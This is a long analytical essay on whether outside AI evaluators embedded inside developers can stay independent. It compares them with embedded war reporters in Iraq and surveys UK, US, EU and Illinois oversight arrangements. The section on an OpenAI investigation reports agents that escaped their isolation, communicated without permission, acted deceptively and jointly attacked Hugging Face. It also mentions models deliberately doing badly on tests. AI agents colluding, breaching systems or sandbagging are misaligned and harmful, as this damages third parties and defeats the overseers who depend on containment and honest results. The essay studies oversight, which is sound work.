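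### The price unilateral reporters paid

Reporters who declined to embed in Iraq in 2003 also gave up access for freedom, at far greater personal risk. Terry Lloyd of ITN was driving towards Basra on 22 March with two cameramen and an interpreter when American and Iraqi forces opened fire around them. Lloyd and the interpreter, Hussein Osman, died. Cameraman Fred Nérac disappeared, and only his colleague Daniel Demoustier survived. On 8 April an American tank shell killed two cameramen at the Palestine Hotel in Baghdad, where much of the foreign press was staying. Embedded journalists died in the war too, but the soldiers around them knew who they were and could provide armed protection and medical help.

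Reporters who weren't embedded with military units could visit hospitals and bombed streets and ask Iraqis what had happened, but they saw less of the military operation. A reporter who reached a burnt-out car might establish who had died in it but usually couldn't learn what orders the soldiers had received or what they thought they were shooting at. Reporters who refused the Pentagon's terms could still face other restrictions. Until the government fell, those in Baghdad depended on Iraqi officials for visas and had to work with government minders.

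An evaluator that stays outside risks a closed account or a lawyer's letter, which is trivial compared with the physical danger to a unilateral (non-embedded) war reporter. But the evaluator gives up more access, because it cannot reach an unreleased model on its own, whereas a unilateral reporter with luck and courage could drive to the fighting.

### What refusal leaves to the company

Lack of access is the most serious problem for evaluators who would stay outside. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that outsiders can do some evaluations without a company's help but will sometimes need access to its systems. A safe harbour would make it safer to test public models, but it would not reveal how a developer uses its unreleased ones. If every evaluator had refused to enter OpenAI after the Hugging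 Face break-in, the company would have written almost all of the account of what went wrong on its side.

Even if evaluators accept bad terms, the public may still have to rely on the company's account. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only OpenAI model, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may learn something important, but readers of the public report will still have only OpenAI's statements about the models that outsiders cannot test.

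Evaluators can also refuse in order to bargain for better terms. They have more bargaining power if they refuse together, because a developer can easily replace one evaluator but would struggle to replace all the credible ones. In October 2025, nearly all the large American news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes together because they would not accept new restrictions on reporting. They kept covering the department through documents, Congress and officials willing to talk. Evaluators would find a joint refusal harder to sustain, because they have fewer other sources and the developer could turn to consulting firms with less to lose. Apollo started work on terms below its own standard, which suggests how hard it is to turn down access.

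The case for refusing is strongest when the terms stop an evaluator from reporting on what it went in to examine, or from telling readers how little it saw. It is much weaker when the evaluator can freely state its main conclusions and describe the gaps in what it saw, as METR could at Anthropic. Evaluators don't all have to make the same choice. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue its fully public research. Organisations that stay outside can also scrutinise the evaluators who go in, as Nightingale did when it told the public that Apollo's access was too limited.

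## The case for access granted by law

The developer decides which evaluators get access, whether they accept its terms or refuse them. People who favour access granted by law see this as the underlying problem. In their view, an evaluator is independent only if the developer cannot turn it away. A better contract can make an evaluator less dependent, but the developer still has to agree to it.

Governments require on-site inspections in other industries where a hidden fault could hurt many people. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among them. AI developers do not yet face requirements as strong, although the rules changed a good deal during 2026.

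### Guests and inspectors

An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI enters by agreement with the company and leaves when that agreement ends. An inspector has a legal right to enter without the company's consent, and usually also has the power to compel documents and a duty to report what they show.

United States law gives government inspectors this kind of access to drug factories. An inspector from the Food and Drug Administration who presents credentials and a written notice may enter at any reasonable time, and a company that refuses breaks the law. The inspector can examine records, equipment and processes, but not some material, such as pricing data. The inspector must give the company a written list of certain serious faults before leaving, and must also send the government a copy.

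The right of entry matters most to an evaluator worried about its next visit, because an inspector with that right cannot lose access over a harsh report. The power to compel documents lets an inspector address gaps that an invited evaluator can only describe. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved and could only tell readers so. An inspector could have ordered OpenAI to make the model available.

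An inspector with a legal duty to report who finds something alarming must tell an authority that can act. An observer invited by the company may not report it, either because they signed confidentiality terms or because they think raising it privately with the company will do more good. But the authority may keep the finding confidential, so the public doesn't necessarily learn more from an inspector than from an invited observer.

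Reporters nearly always need permission from the institutions they cover to work inside them. The main exception in the United States is the criminal courtroom, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the press and public have a constitutional right to attend criminal trials. A judge needs a strong reason to close a trial and cannot exclude a newspaper for its critical coverage. The publisher Larry Flynt later sued for a similar right to send reporters from *Hustler* magazine with American ground troops in Afghanistan, but a federal appeals court held in 2004 that the Constitution gives the press no right to embed.

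No arrangement for frontier AI yet gives outsiders everything an inspector has. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Testing under voluntary agreements |
| CAISI and the US early-access framework | Yes | Framework finished in August 2026 but still secret |
| White House Accord | Yes, though six companies have promised to hire auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
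| EU AI Office | No, within limits | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but it chooses the auditor | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Government testing institutes without powers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. It has tested frontier models since its founding in November 2023, often before release, but it does not certify them as safe. Developers take part voluntarily, and no British statute lets the institute demand access to a model or delay a release.

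The institute publishes research on testing methods and some results for named models. Its December 2025 report drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly described trends across them. Developers also summarise the institute's findings in their own safety reports, which gives them some say over what readers learn.

A developer can hold back nearly anything from a tester that has no legal powers, so the institute can only ask for what it wants. It has said good testing requires a version of the model without its usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. It also wants to see the developer's own test results, and suggests that developers promise not to log its questions.

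Time is often short as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute had this little time even though it is part of a government. Such a short period gives evaluators few chances to fix a faulty test or follow up an odd result, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

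The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a notice from its parent agency, NIST. It leads a taskforce of more than 10 agencies, with experts from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). These experts give it an advantage over private evaluators, who can't normally use classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks to judge what information a model can provide.

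In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreements built on earlier voluntary ones and that testing would take place in classified environments. The department then removed the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. That made it even harder for outsiders to learn what the companies had agreed to show.

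CAISI used to publish some of its results. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, cited two of its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in a letter to the White House. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI could test them without any company's permission. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new presidential order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

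### Early access and hired auditors in the United States

President Trump signed the new order on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models early. The text in the Federal Register allows a developer to discuss with officials whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.

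The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days fall before the release to those partners, not before the public release. Officials could therefore see a model earlier than in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation. But the order expressly bars using this part to create a compulsory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight for national security, short of formal licensing.

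The order also made much of the testing secret. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter.

Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

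Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records it withheld. The 30 records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal papers. The public therefore knows less about the terms on which companies show models to the US government than about Transluce's terms at OpenAI, which Transluce has described publicly.

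The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) instead calls for companies to hire their own auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

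Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that lets its auditor see very little. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that broke its pledge would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

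### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Union has gone further than the United States or Britain. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if officials are investigating a serious risk across the EU, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual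 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So the developer cannot lawfully refuse, which is the main difference between an inspector and a guest. But the act's provisions on general-purpose models concern documents and models, and give officials no right to work in the developer's office and watch how its staff respond to alerts. The powers also apply mainly to models on the European market. It is much less clear that they apply to models the developer uses only for its own research, which are the models many supporters of embedding worry about most.

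The EU's Code of Practice covers more routine evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

The rule has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. It also doesn't need one if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Developers include any available reports from outside evaluators in the risk report they send to the AI Office, so a regulator can see a finding even if the public never does.

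However, the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the code requires only "appropriate" access, which could mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A January paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes a specific level of access for each of these three standards. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine and modify its internal workings and receive comprehensive information. Unless regulators adopt similar definitions, a developer can argue that a few days of remote testing is appropriate.

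### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

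The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest AI models, if their annual revenue is above $500 million, to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. This is much stronger than a request that the company can decline. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who cannot take notes away will find it harder to check a suspicion later or prove it to anyone else.

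The act also requires the auditor's report to describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

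The act gives even the state's own officials a right only to a redacted version of the report, with no power to demand the unredacted one. It also exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

A bigger limitation is that the auditor checks only whether the developer has met the act's requirements. These are largely to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the developer writes that framework itself. Suppose a company promises to review every serious alert within 30 days. An auditor might confirm that it always does, though a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in that time. Such an audit would still serve Amodei's aim of checking that companies keep their promises.

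The developer also chooses its auditor, and nothing in the act stops it from replacing one that wrote a critical report. The penalties are small. A company that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. By comparison, the maximum European fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

### Goodwill, political control and secrecy

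One objection to relying on governments is that most of their testers also need the companies' permission. UK AISI tests models that companies choose to share, and they could stop sharing them if it made itself unwelcome. It may even have more to lose than a private evaluator, because losing access would also embarrass ministers.

Supporters can reply that this is a reason to give such institutes legal powers. They are largely right, but an inspector can compel a company to hand over a log only after learning that the log exists, and the company's engineers are the people most likely to mention it. Engineers may speak less freely to somebody whose report could lead to a fine, so a government inspector could not count on the openness that Anthropic encouraged its staff to show METR.

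Protection for employees who speak up can help. The Illinois act forbids developers from punishing staff who handle serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But it does not list the outside auditor, who is probably the outsider those staff would see most often, among the people they may safely report to.

Most of the evidence for the charge of political control comes from CAISI. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had forced out both. By October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White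 House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. So far, there is evidence that the government has withheld findings, but not that it has rewritten them. Others argued that a closer link to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

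A well-written statute could reduce political control by fixing a director's term and requiring regular publication. The Associated Press gives the example of the US agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its results although it too belongs to the executive branch. Illinois avoids some of the political risk by using private auditors, but they depend on the developer for next year's work. Legislators can reduce an evaluator's dependence on politicians or on the company, but it is hard to reduce both at once.

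Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model could help someone attack a power grid would help attackers, and the results of classified tests may reveal what the state knows. Secrecy is also less of a problem if the government acts on what it finds. An official who learns of a dangerous flaw can press the developer to fix it without telling anyone else. But if the official does nothing, the public has no way to find out.

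The usual answer is to publish the general result and withhold the dangerous details. Budd, who supports the NSA's work on AI, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because its findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe models. Some results still became public during the pause. In August, Khanna quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI, which found that the safeguards on a Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A legal duty to publish would be more reliable than occasional disclosure, particularly if officials also had to explain what they removed, as developers must in Illinois.

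Most of these laws are too new to have shown whether they work, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Until then, anyone who goes inside a developer will usually be there at its invitation. As embedding matures, Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to a government body when other safeguards have failed to resolve them. Without employing any inspectors, a legislature could require embedded evaluators to report these concerns and could void any contract that would stop them.

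## What can be seen from inside, and what is missed

Supporters and opponents of embedding disagree partly about how much an evaluator gains from being inside a company. Supporters think an insider learns things nobody could find out from outside, while critics think someone who sees only what is near them can miss a great deal. Reporters' experience in Iraq in 2003 supports both views.

In early April that year, American soldiers fired on a car carrying 13 Iraqi civilians. The Pentagon said the driver had ignored shouts and warning shots, and that seven people had died. William Branigin of the *Washington Post*, who was embedded with the division involved, saw the shooting. According to the American Journalism Review, he reported that the soldiers had not fired warning shots quickly enough and that 10 people had died, five of them children. His article quoted what the captain and his crew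 said to each other at the time. A reporter who arrived an hour later might have counted the dead, but could hardly have reconstructed that conversation.

### How a reporter's position shaped the coverage

The sociologist Andrew Lindner studied what reporters in different positions wrote about the invasion of Iraq in *Among the Troops* (*Social Problems*, 2009). Lindner and two assistants read up to five articles by each English-language print reporter there between 19 March and 1 May 2003, for a total of 742 articles by 156 journalists from 67 news organisations.

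Lindner's *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, an account for general readers in Contexts, compares embedded reporters with unilateral reporters who stayed in Baghdad and unilateral reporters who roamed the country, often with a hired vehicle and guards. The table shows how often each group covered certain subjects, with figures from that account and from Penn State's *Embedded reporting influences war coverage, study shows*.

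| Share of articles with | Embedded | Roaming | Baghdad-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier as a source | 93% | 43% | 24% |
| Combat | 46% | 46% | 35% |
| Military movements | 52% | 41% | 28% |
| A human-interest story about a soldier | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| Civilian deaths | 12% | 30% | 50% |

Embedded reporters covered the fighting as often as roaming reporters did, but they seldom mentioned dead civilians, although at least 2,100 died in those six weeks. In both the roaming and the Baghdad-based groups, about three-quarters of the articles quoted an Iraqi. The Baghdad-based reporters, however, wrote little about soldiers' lives. The roaming reporters came closest to covering both sides.

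Before the war, many critics predicted that reporters who lived with soldiers would come to sympathise with them. Lindner was more convinced by a simpler explanation, that embedded reporters could not go where they liked. George Wilson, who was embedded for *National Journal*, compared the experience to running second in a dogsled team, with a good view of the dog in front but no way to leave the harness and explore. Even a reporter who disliked the army would have written mostly about soldiers, because they were the people within reach.

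The study can't prove that movement alone made the difference. An editor with a colleague already in Baghdad might have told an embedded reporter to concentrate on the troops. But sympathy with the army does not explain why the Baghdad-based reporters also had such a narrow view, and their location does. Lindner counted subjects and did not judge accuracy or tone. Other researchers found embedded coverage more favourable in tone, but a reporter who did not favour the army could still have produced the pattern in the table.

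Television reports from the first week of the war show how someone can state facts and still give a misleading picture. *Embedded Reporters*, a study by the Project for Excellence in Journalism, examined 108 embedded reports that five American networks broadcast on three of the war's first six days. It classed 94% of them as mainly factual rather than analysis or opinion. About 61% were live and unedited, and in 77% viewers heard only from the reporter. Combat or its results were the subject of 41%, but none showed a person being hit. Only 6% were mainly about a group of subjects that included civilians and humanitarian aid.

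One of these reports, on 22 March, showed Iraqi soldiers who had surrendered to US marines. The prisoners were real, but the researchers thought the report suggested that Iraqis were surrendering widely and without violence. A day later it was clear that many were fighting harder than expected. The reporter could not tell from one group of prisoners what the rest of the Iraqi army was doing.

The researchers did not compare these embedded reports with reports by journalists who were not embedded, so they could not say how much of the pattern came from embedding and how much from live television. They still thought embedding served Americans far better than the press pools of 1991 had.

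A BBC-commissioned study from Cardiff University comes closest to separating a reporter's position from bias. *Too close for comfort?* (Lewis, Threadgold and colleagues, 2004) examined the role of embedded reporters in the Iraq war, and the wider research covered 1,500 reports, according to DefenceTalk. In an article that Trinidad and Tobago Newsday reprinted as *Facts in the line of fire*, the researchers wrote that most embedded journalists had tried to protect their objectivity and had managed to do so on key issues. Embedded reporters often corrected misleading claims by the military. Their accounts of how Iraqis reacted to the invasion were mixed and evenly balanced, as were those from reporters in Baghdad.

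This fits Lindner's results, because the two studies measured different things. Lindner counted how often Iraqis appeared in the coverage, while the Cardiff team looked at whether accounts of their reactions favoured the invasion. A reporter can describe Iraqis fairly and still rarely meet any. The embedded reporters stressed to the Cardiff researchers that they were giving only one side of the story. British broadcasters kept the worst images off the air, and many viewers said the front-line footage was like a war film.

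An honest evaluator can still give an unbalanced picture. If a developer gives a team six weeks with its monitoring system, the team will mostly write about monitoring, and every sentence may be true. The omissions are harder to spot than a biased sentence, because readers have to know what else the team could have examined.

### False negatives and false positives

Evaluators who test a model remotely also have a narrow view. They can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate how dangerous the model is (a false positive). In their January paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues discuss how evaluators can reduce both errors with more access to the model, more information about it and more time.

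Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. The lowest allows only queries, which they suggest might be enough for a minor update. The middle level offers substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to different possible words. They would use this level for a large gain in ability. The highest includes white-box access, the ability to examine and modify those internal workings, and they would use it when a decision to release a model depends on the result.

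Evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task when it is refusing or deliberately doing badly. They are more likely to tell the difference if they can read the model's reasoning. Training the model further may also reveal an ability that ordinary requests do not.

Outside evaluators have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Time matters because a model may fail several times before it succeeds. If a model can complete a dangerous task on one attempt in five, an evaluator with time for only five attempts has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time. With 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%. Limits on how many requests an evaluator can send have the same effect as too little time.

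Limited access can also cause false positives. An evaluator in a hurry may report a surprising success without checking whether the test was faulty. One who knows nothing about the training data may mistake a memorised answer for real skill. One who tests a model without its usual filters, and has no information about those filters, may overstate what an ordinary user could do with it. Developers therefore have their own reason to give evaluators more access, since it can correct findings that overstate what a model can do.

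Embedding can help with all of these problems, but only if the access terms allow it. A remote tester who has a month and white-box access may learn more about a model than someone who spends two days in the developer's office and can't run it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was deep in some ways and very narrow in others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, so they worked there for six days in all.

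The extra time greatly improved their evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts, records of what each AI agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed agents that contributed in less obvious ways. After the evaluators pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts.

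The evaluators then checked how complete this evidence was by taking a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Someone outside the company given the same files might not have known what was missing or been able to get it so quickly.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the main model involved to see whether it would behave the same way again, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

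OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The evaluators were not to examine:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
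- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI stopped at 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But at a public conference in August, the company said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The evaluators were in OpenAI's offices that month but could not investigate the unauthorized communication or the later compromises.

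The question about training may be the most important one they had to leave unanswered, because the answer could help prevent another incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks answering it would require. Investigators would search the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened before. More thorough work would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This would require far more access than a set of transcripts provides.

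Despite their remarkable access, the evaluators also had more evidence than they could read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of it. That model was made by OpenAI, the company they were investigating, and was one of the models involved in the break-in. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the evaluators could only partly check. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive.

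On 26 August, METR and Redwood published a 91-page report and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The METR and Redwood report established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also explained in detail what the evaluators could not examine and why they might be wrong.

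OpenAI acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The evaluators did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but has to rely mainly on OpenAI for an explanation of why the safeguards failed. OpenAI says that advisers it engaged, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

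The investigation is good evidence that an insider can learn more than an outsider, because nobody outside the company could have read those transcripts. It is weaker evidence that the public can learn from a short embedded assessment whether a company is safe. Much of what the evaluators missed resulted from an agreement about scope, which a longer stay would not have changed.

### What an embedded evaluator is badly placed to see

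Even with unlimited access to a company, an evaluator would see little of what happens to people outside it. In their September paper on embedding, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of models. They chose these areas because the risks are urgent and hard to examine any other way. But an evaluator who covers only these areas could write as little about the public as embedded reporters wrote about Iraqi civilians.

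A developer's records might show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine, but they usually won't show whether the person did so or became ill. People who have never used the product, such as the victim of a fraud that someone else planned with a model's help, may not appear in the records at all. To learn what happened in such cases, a researcher has to speak to patients, doctors, fraud investigators or victims.

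An evaluator inside one company also can't easily tell whether a problem is specific to that company. If its staff take two days to review a serious alert, that may be unusually slow or faster than at any other company. Long familiarity with the company doesn't help, because the evaluator would need information about its competitors.

Outsiders may also hold evidence about the company's conduct. Hugging Face kept records of the attack on its systems and published a timeline. According to that timeline, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts at OpenAI supported this. METR could therefore check one important date against a source that OpenAI did not control.

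### Combining inside and outside work

Many news organisations dealt with the limits of embedding by also sending reporters elsewhere. *Lens crafters*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes Katherine Skiba of the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*, who said that nobody had expected embedded reporters to tell the whole story and that war is "a big enough story for many voices and vantage points".

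How well this worked depended on the newspaper. In Lindner's sample, roaming reporters wrote 52% of the *New York Times* articles, embedded reporters 37% and Baghdad-based reporters 12%, according to Penn State. Embedded reporters wrote all of the *USA Today* articles. Roaming reporters cost much more, so mostly large national papers and news agencies paid for them. Across the whole sample, embedded reporters wrote 71% of the front-page articles. Someone who read only one newspaper, or only front pages, could easily have missed the other views.

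Outside reporting also had errors. A correspondent writing in Nieman Reports' *Eroding Freedoms* recalled that reporters could go to the scene of a shooting and interview witnesses rather than rely on the military's version. But the witnesses often disagreed, and some accounts were completely fabricated. People who report harm from an AI system can also be mistaken, and an outsider often can't tell without the developer's records.

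Inside and outside evaluators could help each other. Suppose several doctors notice that patients have followed the same dangerous advice from a chatbot. They can establish that the patients were harmed, but not how often the model gives that advice or whether the developer knew. An embedded evaluator could check the company's records for both. An embedded evaluator who finds a worrying tendency in an internal model could also suggest that outsiders test for it in the public version, if the access terms allowed the disclosure.

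Sending questions into a company should be easier than getting evidence out, because a question from an outsider, such as a doctor, reveals no trade secrets. But the embedded evaluator must be free to pursue that question. The team at OpenAI had seven agreed questions, and a new one from outside would have needed OpenAI's consent.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest involving several evaluation organisations that together have all the expertise the work requires. The teams could catch one another's technical mistakes, but if they all work inside developers, none will see much of the public. Some of the money for evaluation would be better spent on studying users and bystanders, even though the findings may be less striking than a report based on secret documents.

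Someone also has to combine the findings fairly. The Cardiff researchers found that television presenters were seven times as likely to mention jubilant Iraqis as disgruntled ones, although reporters in the field had sent balanced accounts. Broadcasters also repeated four stories from the war that proved unfounded, including one about an uprising in Basra, and questioned them in only about one in ten references. Newspapers and broadcasters at least had editors whose job was to compare their reporters' accounts. Nobody yet has that job for AI evaluation, so readers mostly have to combine an embedded evaluator's report with outside evidence themselves.

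## Whether working alongside people softens judgment of them

Embedded reporters in Iraq wrote mostly about soldiers, which Lindner, writing in Contexts, attributed to their having little chance to meet anyone else. This doesn't settle whether they also judged the soldiers more kindly than a stranger would have. The same question applies to evaluators who eat lunch every day with the engineers whose safeguards they are testing. After three months, they might rate a flaw as less serious than they would have on their first day.

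A clean test would ask people who were close to a military unit, and people who were not, to judge the same events. Researchers who studied the Iraq war could only compare the published work of embedded reporters with that of other reporters, and their findings depended a good deal on what they measured.

### Two studies of newspapers

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), predicted softer coverage from embedded journalists for two reasons. People who live together confide in each other and usually become friendly, and danger speeds this up. Newcomers also pick up a unit's values, sometimes before they arrive, and 238 journalists had trained at military boot camps. One correspondent quoted in the paper said, "We absolutely want our unit to be successful."

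The researchers collected 291 articles about combat that four large American newspapers published during the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War in 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military on six seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise and worthless to valuable. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27 and those by non-embedded reporters 3.42, where 4 is neutral. Embedded reporters also portrayed individual soldiers as more trustworthy, at 4.66 against 3.92 on a five-point scale.

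This comparison combines articles about different wars. The paper gives tone ratings for 145 non-embedded articles but for only 120 articles of any kind about Iraq, so at least 25 of the non-embedded articles were about Afghanistan or the Gulf War. The averages and spreads are consistent only if some of the articles classed as embedded were also about an earlier war. Still, average tone differed between the wars by at most 0.4 points, so combining them probably doesn't explain the whole 0.85-point gap between embedded and non-embedded articles.

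Haigh, Pfau and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem in *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* by studying Iraq alone. They sampled every third day from the first three weeks of the invasion and from three weeks in November 2004, when American forces were fighting in Fallujah. Their sample had 452 articles from the same four newspapers, only 50 of them by embedded reporters.

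| | Pfau and colleagues | Haigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded articles rated for tone | 94 | 50 |
| Non-embedded articles rated for tone | 145 | 375 |
| Average tone, embedded (midpoint 4) | 4.27 | 4.48 |
| Average tone, non-embedded | 3.42 | 4.13 |
| Gap in standard deviations | About 1.0 | About 0.5 |

The second study found a gap about half as large. Embedding accounted for about 4% of the variation in tone and 7% of the variation in how trustworthy the soldiers seemed, so most of the difference between articles had other causes. The coders also judged embedded articles more authoritative, at 5.24 against 4.76. If readers agreed, they would have been more willing to believe the coverage that was kinder to the military.

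The choice of coders weakens both studies. They were public affairs staff from the US Department of Defense who were taking a university course, four in the first study and six in the second. Pfau and colleagues answer that any bias would have affected both kinds of article. But embedded reporters wrote much more about particular soldiers and units, so a coder who favored stories about soldiers would have raised the embedded scores more. The coders also worked out from each article whether its author was embedded, so they knew which group they were rating.

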